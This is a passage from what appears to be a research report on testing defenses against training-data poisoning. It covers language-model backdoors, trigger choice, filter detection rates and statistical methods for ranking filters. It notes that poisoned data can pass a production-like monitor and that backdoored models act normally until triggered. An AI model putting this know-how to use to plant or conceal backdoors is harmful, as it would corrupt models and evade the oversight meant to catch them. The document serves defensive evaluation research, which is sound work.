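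The effect of clean data is also hard to predict. In *Homeopathic Learning*, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect by themselves, but with 100,000 similar clean ones added, the model showed the unwanted behavior in 72% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. A developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is safe.

### How far the results carry over

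The attack's success varies by subject and model. Draganov and colleagues repeated it without filters for 30 public figures. On Gemma-3-12B, ASR rose by more than 10 points for only six, including Albert Einstein and Nelson Mandela, and didn't rise at all for Pablo Picasso. The Reagan attack reached 96% on Qwen3-14B but 6% on Gemma-4-12B. Each pair of subject and model therefore needs its own baseline without filters.

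A developer might also notice that the poisoned data lowered the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after training on the clean dataset and between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned datasets from the filter comparison. GPT-4.1 fell less, from 70% to between 50% and 64%. But a real developer wouldn't have a clean version to compare with and might blame the lower scores on the models' short answers, since all of the datasets trained them to be brief. The losses were generally smaller with a second set of poisoned datasets, which came from a stronger model.

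Draganov and colleagues list only ASR for the filtered datasets, so the effect of the filters on MMLU-Pro scores is unknown.

Questioning the trained model worked better than filtering its data, at least for the simple version of the attack. Draganov and colleagues asked models about their preferences and had GPT-5 review the answers. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of a model trained on the simple attack, but also in 30% of those for an unpoisoned model. The same check did much worse on the backdoored models, which behave normally until a prompt mentions Reagan.

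### Detectors on a dataset with 2% poison

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) reports a comparison that avoids the problem of having no clean data. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary math exercises. The poison makes the trained model more likely to reveal other contributors' training questions, so the attack's success is measured by the share of those questions that an attacker can recover.

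They tested three text anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and score each example by how unusual it is. CVDD learns a set of typical contexts, DATE learns by solving small puzzles about the text, and SIK converts sentence embeddings into a simpler form. They ran each detector on the prompts, the answers, and both together. They also asked a language model to judge each prompt-answer pair for quality and safety.

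Furukawa and Oprea summarize the results with F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows each method's F1, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that finds no poison. F1 stays low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter can't score well by deleting everything. In this test, deleting everything would give an F1 of about 0.04, and deleting 2% of the examples at random would give about 0.02.

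| Method | Prompts only | Answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Model as judge | – | – | 0.024 |

Only CVDD did clearly better than chance. Its best result, on the answers, had a precision of 37% and a recall of 39%, which implies that it flagged about 103 answers, about 38 of them poisoned. Five of the ten tests found no poison.

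DATE's score on the prompts does not show its recall of 40%, which would be the highest in the comparison. However, Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, and the published figures imply that only about five distinct poisoned prompts remained, of which DATE found two. The model acting as judge flagged more than 200 examples, of which about four were poisoned, as would be expected from choosing the same number at random.

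The detectors' results also depend on Furukawa and Oprea having set each one to flag 2% of the examples, which is the true share of poison.

Even at its best, CVDD would probably not have stopped the attack, because it missed about 60 of the poisoned answers. In a separate test on the same kind of data, training Qwen2.5-14B with 50 poisoned examples raised the share of training questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word, from 2.4% to 8.8%. The 60 missed answers might be weaker than average, but Furukawa and Oprea didn't retrain a model on the filtered data to find out.

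Harmful data can also get past a model's review without any trigger or odd wording. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data could pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned.

### Language-model suites and the missing filters

The main benchmark suites for language models don't compare training-data filters. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran more than 200 experiments with eight attacks in *BackdoorLLM*, which *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes as one of the first suites for studying backdoors in language models. Six of the suite's seven defenses repair the trained model or change how it produces text. The seventh is a model that judges whether a prompt contains a backdoor, and it struggled on the only task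 for which *BackdoorLLM* describes its results.

The suite also shows how a wrong baseline can make a defense look more effective than it is. In one task, a trigger makes Llama-2-7B answer harmful requests. For this task, the defense table in *BackdoorLLM* lists an ASR of 96% with no defense and between 83% and 86% with five of the six defenses, an apparent improvement of at least 10 points.

However, the five undefended figures behind that average are identical to the paper's main results for a different task, sentiment classification. For harmful requests, the main results give 84%. Against that baseline, the five defenses had no effect, and only CleanGen, which acts while the model writes its answer, lowered the figure, to 42%.

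*PoisonBench* covers preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to teach a model how to respond. Its main experiments measure how vulnerable 22 models are and include no defense. They do show how much a filter could achieve, because they relate the attack's effect to the poisoned share r. For Llama-3-8B and an attack that makes the model mention Tesla, the fitted line for the frequency f of mentions is

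ln f = 143r − 7.4

A filter that cut the poisoned share from 3% to 1% would make the mentions about 18 times rarer, assuming the poisoned examples it missed were typical. Because the dataset's size was fixed, we can't tell from the line whether the share or the number of poisons mattered.

The suite's default trigger, "What do you think?", is a poor choice for testing filters on some models. On Llama-3-8B, it produced an attack success score of 5.6%, while the word "SUDO" produced 97%. Triggers that didn't fit the surrounding text generally worked better, and a word-frequency filter is also most likely to catch them. A fair test would include a strong trigger that is common in ordinary text.

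Later work has used the suite to build attacks. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts the suite's training procedure to test preference data in which 10% of the pairs are poisoned. OpenBackdoor compares text filters, but only on classifiers.

Researchers can still use the language-model suites to test filters, since Li, Huang and colleagues have published their datasets. Draganov and colleagues took their BadMagick data from those datasets. An experimenter could mix such data with clean examples so that it makes up, say, 1%, 10% and 50% of the total, and measure recall and the false positive rate on the same dataset. Each share would also need an undefended baseline and a random-deletion control.

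## Telling a real difference from noise, and what a report must contain

The result of every poisoning experiment depends partly on chance, because the target, the images the attacker alters, the network's starting weights and the order of the training images can all change between runs. Two equally good filters will therefore rarely have the same attack success rate (ASR), so an experimenter has to work out how large a gap chance alone could produce before ranking them.

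### How precise a success rate is

Suppose an attack succeeds in a share p of N independent trials. The standard error, which measures how far such a share typically strays from the true rate, is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

A range of about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate is a 95% confidence interval. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues reported standard errors with their baseline results. The hidden trigger backdoor's measured rate of 69% has a standard error of 4.6 points over 100 trials, so its interval runs from 60% to 78%.

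The standard error of the gap between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In Yang and colleagues' 200-pass runs, the attack succeeded on 10 of 100 datasets after spectral signatures and on 11 after activation clustering. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the one-point gap is no evidence that the filters differ.

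The formula fails near zero. If no attack succeeds, it gives an error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. An exact calculation instead finds the highest true rate that would still produce no successes 2.5% of the time. For 20 trials, solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025 gives 17%. For 100 trials, the limit is 3.6%. One success in 20 is compatible with true rates from 0.1% to 25%, so the 0% and 5% entries in the SAGE comparison give almost the same information.

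The next table gives the number of trials each filter needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap (80% power), at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that each filter gets separate trials. The rates come from Yang and colleagues' 200-pass runs, except in the 10% against 5% example.

| Rates to tell apart | Example | Trials per filter |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 10% | No filter, spectral signatures | 25 |
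| 10% and 2.3% | Spectral signatures, weakest EPIC | 150 |
| 10% and 5% | Two fairly good filters | 435 |
| 2.3% and 0.7% | Weakest EPIC, strongest EPIC | 900 |
| 11% and 10% | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | 14,750 |

Ranking two good filters takes much more compute than showing that one filter has an effect. At 78 minutes per from-scratch run, 435 trials take 24 days of GPU time for each filter, not counting the time to run the filter itself.

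Pooling related tests recovers some precision. Han and colleagues ran 20 trials in each of nine CIFAR-10 settings, or 180 per filter. In those 180 trials, the attacks succeeded 128 times with no filter, 15 times with Deep k-NN, nine times with EPIC and between one and three times with SAGE. SAGE's lead over Deep k-NN is too large to be chance, but its lead over EPIC is borderline. Pooling may also overstate the precision, because trials at different perturbation bounds aren't independent if they reuse the same targets.

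### Giving every filter the same poisoned data

Some targets are easier to attack than others, so if each filter faces its own random draw, one may get the easier targets. The choice of images to poison also matters, especially at low poison rates, as Wu and colleagues found. Running every filter on the same poisoned datasets removes both sources of chance variation from the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to testing language models, likewise recommends that when two models answer the same questions, the analysis use the difference on each question, not the difference between the overall scores.

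McNemar's test is the paired test for success-or-failure results. The experimenter counts b, the datasets on which the attack beats only filter A, and c, those on which it beats only filter B. Datasets on which both filters succeed or both fail don't help to separate them. If the filters are equally good, each of the remaining b + c datasets is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

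Suppose the attack beats filter A on ten of 100 shared datasets and filter B on five. An unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.18 regardless of which datasets those were. If B's five failures are all among A's ten, then b = 5, c = 0 and the paired p-value is 0.03. If the filters never fail on the same dataset, then b = 10, c = 5 and it is 0.21. Pairing helps most when the filters fail on the same datasets. In the best case, where the better filter fails only where the other also fails, about 135 shared datasets are enough to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 5% one, instead of 435 separate datasets per filter.

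Those p-values come from the "mid-p" version of the test, which counts half the probability of the observed result. The older exact version gives 0.06 in the first case, and it can never fall below 0.05 when the filters disagree on fewer than six datasets. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions and preferred mid-p to the exact one. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) compared five tests and found that only McNemar's had an acceptable false-alarm rate when a researcher can run each learning algorithm just once. Dietterich also warned against the ordinary test for a difference between two proportions, which often gave significant results when there was no real difference.

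Comparing five filters in pairs takes ten tests. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 threshold would be 40%. The experimenter can first use Cochran's Q test, an extension of McNemar's, to check whether any of the filters differ, and then test the pairs at a stricter threshold, such as 0.005 for ten pairs. This correction can change a ranking. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of language models and found that, after the correction, a third of the gaps between neighbors on the leaderboard were not significant.

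Readers can run these tests only if the paper lists the outcome for each dataset. Yang and colleagues used the same 100 datasets throughout but published only the totals.

### Training runs that disagree

A backdoor result looks more precise than a targeted one because each classifier is tested on thousands of triggered images. At an ASR of 56% over 9,000 images, the standard error is half a point. But that standard error applies to only one classifier, and a second training run could produce one with a quite different ASR.

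Han and colleagues ran each backdoor test ten times and reported the standard deviation, the typical distance between a single run and the average. Against Wicked-Blended, SPECTRE and Confusion Training had almost the same average ASR, 56% and 57%, but their standard deviations were 7.6 and 0.5 points. Two runs of SPECTRE could easily differ by 10 points, while two runs of Confusion Training would have nearly the same ASR.

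Abad and colleagues tested a wider range of defenses, running each one ten times on a ResNet-18 with 0.5% of CIFAR-100 poisoned by BadNets. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defenses, but attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them, so a single run could have made those defenses look either strong or weak.

Fluctuation between runs may come from the defenses rather than the attack. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), the attack success rate (ASR) of three undefended backdoors, including BadNets, varied by less than half a point across random seeds, which fix a run's random choices. Those runs used CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, however, and a weaker attack can be unstable even without a defense. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a single-seed test on small add-ons to a language model, in which ASR jumped from 1.7% with ten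 poisons to 100% with 25. One seed could not show whether the threshold was that sharp, so the researchers repeated the test with several seeds and more poison counts.

Results can also depend on when training stops. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studies joint training by organizations that hold different facts about the same cases, where an attack could work after one pass through the data and fail after the next. An experimenter should therefore fix the final pass in advance, because picking the one with the lowest ASR would make the filter look more effective than it is.

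For a backdoor, the natural unit to pair is a whole training run. Each run uses a new set of poisons and a new seed, and every filter in that run receives the same poisons. With ten runs, a simple test is to count how often filter A leaves a lower ASR than filter B. Nine wins out of ten give a p-value of 0.02, and eight give 0.11.

Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the mean with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation or the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient of variation works badly for good filters because their mean ASR is close to zero. A filter with a mean ASR of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 point has a coefficient of 100%, while one with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points has a coefficient of 20%, although the first is far more dependable. Listing all ten values avoids this problem.

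Papers also need to define the ± sign. Schwarzschild and colleagues use it for the standard error of a rate, and Han and colleagues for the standard deviation between runs. Yang and colleagues don't define it, but their decimals are consistent with three repeats over the same 100 datasets. One of their EPIC results is "1.0% ± 0.0%", which means only that every repeat had one success. A single success in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 5%.

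The obstacle to repeating runs is the computing time it takes. The successful runs in Abad and colleagues' study took 170 days of computing, and ten repeats of each would have taken more than four and a half years. Including failures, corrections and preparation, the study used a full year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. An experimenter with a fixed amount of computing time will usually learn more by testing fewer settings and repeating each one.

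### What 183 papers left out

The 183 papers in Abad and colleagues' review date from 2018 to 2025, and nearly all came from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 60% of the defenses work on a finished model and a third work during training, so the review describes backdoor research in general more than filters.

Abad and colleagues word two of their best-known figures inconsistently, so both need care. One is the share of defenses tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They write in the introduction that over 73% were tested on one or the other, but in the conclusion that 73% were tested *only* on those two. The introduction's wording is almost certainly right, because they also found that most defenses had been tested on three datasets.

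The detailed count found that about 58% of papers considered an attacker who knows the defense, although the introduction says defenses "almost never" face one. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. The count is more reliable than the introduction's claim, but it doesn't show how hard the designers tried to break their own defense.

Only about 5% of the 183 papers reported running time, and only nine measured how well hidden the attack was. Most also left out the effect on clean data. About 80% published their code, so other researchers could fill in many of the missing results.

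### Comparisons run by a filter's designers

Most of the numbers in this report come from researchers introducing their own filter. No one has measured how much this biases comparisons of poisoning filters, but there is evidence from bioinformatics. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* found that new methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) in the papers that introduced them, but the same methods won only 64% of 77 comparisons in later papers by researchers with no stake in either method. The new methods were better on average, but by less than their designers' results suggested.

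Researchers can bias a comparison toward their own method without being dishonest. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* lists three causes: choosing a dataset where the new method does well, choosing a setting that favors it, and adjusting it to the test data during development. Researchers also know their own method best. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* therefore defines a neutral study as one whose researchers have no preferred method and, as a group, about equal experience with all of them.

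Few studies meet that standard completely. Abad and colleagues came close, but four of them had designed BAN, one of the defenses they tested. BAN looks for backdoors in finished models and appeared only in a separate case study, so the overlap shouldn't affect their results for filters.

When a filter's designers run the comparison, their ranking of the older filters is usually more trustworthy than the new filter's place, since they have no reason to prefer one rival to another. Rows in which the new filter loses are also informative, and Han and colleagues report several. Against Narcissus, for example, activation clustering left a lower ASR than SAGE. If a new filter leads narrowly in every row, an independent group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

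### A checklist, applied to one table

A statistical test cannot make a comparison valid if the two rates measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this mistake undermines many conclusions from red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. A report on filters must therefore define success before measuring how often it occurs. The next table lists what else to include and shows whether Yang and colleagues' 2022 comparison of EPIC with older filters includes each item.

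| What to report | Error it prevents | In Yang and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one success | Comparing targeted ASR with backdoor ASR | Yes: one target per dataset |
| ASR and accuracy with no filter, same training | Crediting a filter for stopping a failed attack | Yes, for both training lengths |
| Number of poisons, ε and dataset size | Treating a weak attack as a strong one | Yes: 500 poisons among 50,000 images, ε of 8 |
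| Number of trials, with intervals | Ranking filters by luck | 100 trials, no intervals |
| Same poisoned datasets, with each outcome listed | Giving one filter easier attacks | Same datasets, totals only |
| Repeated runs, with ± defined | Taking one lucky run for a typical one | EPIC only, ± undefined |
| Poisoned and clean examples removed | Hiding a large loss of data | EPIC only, as shares in graphs |
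| Random deletion of as many examples | Mistaking the effect of less data for detection | No |
| Accuracy after filtering clean data | Overlooking the cost when there is no attack | No |
| Every filter's settings and how the experimenter chose them | Handicapping the rivals | EPIC's settings only |
| Running time on the same hardware | Recommending a filter too slow to use | Yes |
| An attack designed to evade the filter | Mistaking an unprepared attacker for a weak one | Argument only |
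| Who designed which filter | Overrating the new method | Clear from the text |

The comparison still clearly shows that every filter in the 200-pass runs reduced ASR from 45%. EPIC's lead on ASR over the two older filters is probably real. The two-point accuracy gap between those older filters is reliable because each figure averages 100 networks. The differences in ASR among EPIC's three strengths are too small to rank them.

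Yang and colleagues could have filled most of the gaps with little extra computation. The older filters produce removal counts as they run, just as EPIC does, and a few runs on clean data would have shown how much accuracy each filter loses when there is no attack. Deleting images at random from all 100 datasets and retraining would have taken at most 130 GPU hours for each filter.

The lack of an attack designed against EPIC is more serious. Yang and colleagues assumed a worst case in which the attacker knows the defense, but they tested EPIC on poisoned datasets that the attack's designers had already published, and had made without knowing about EPIC.
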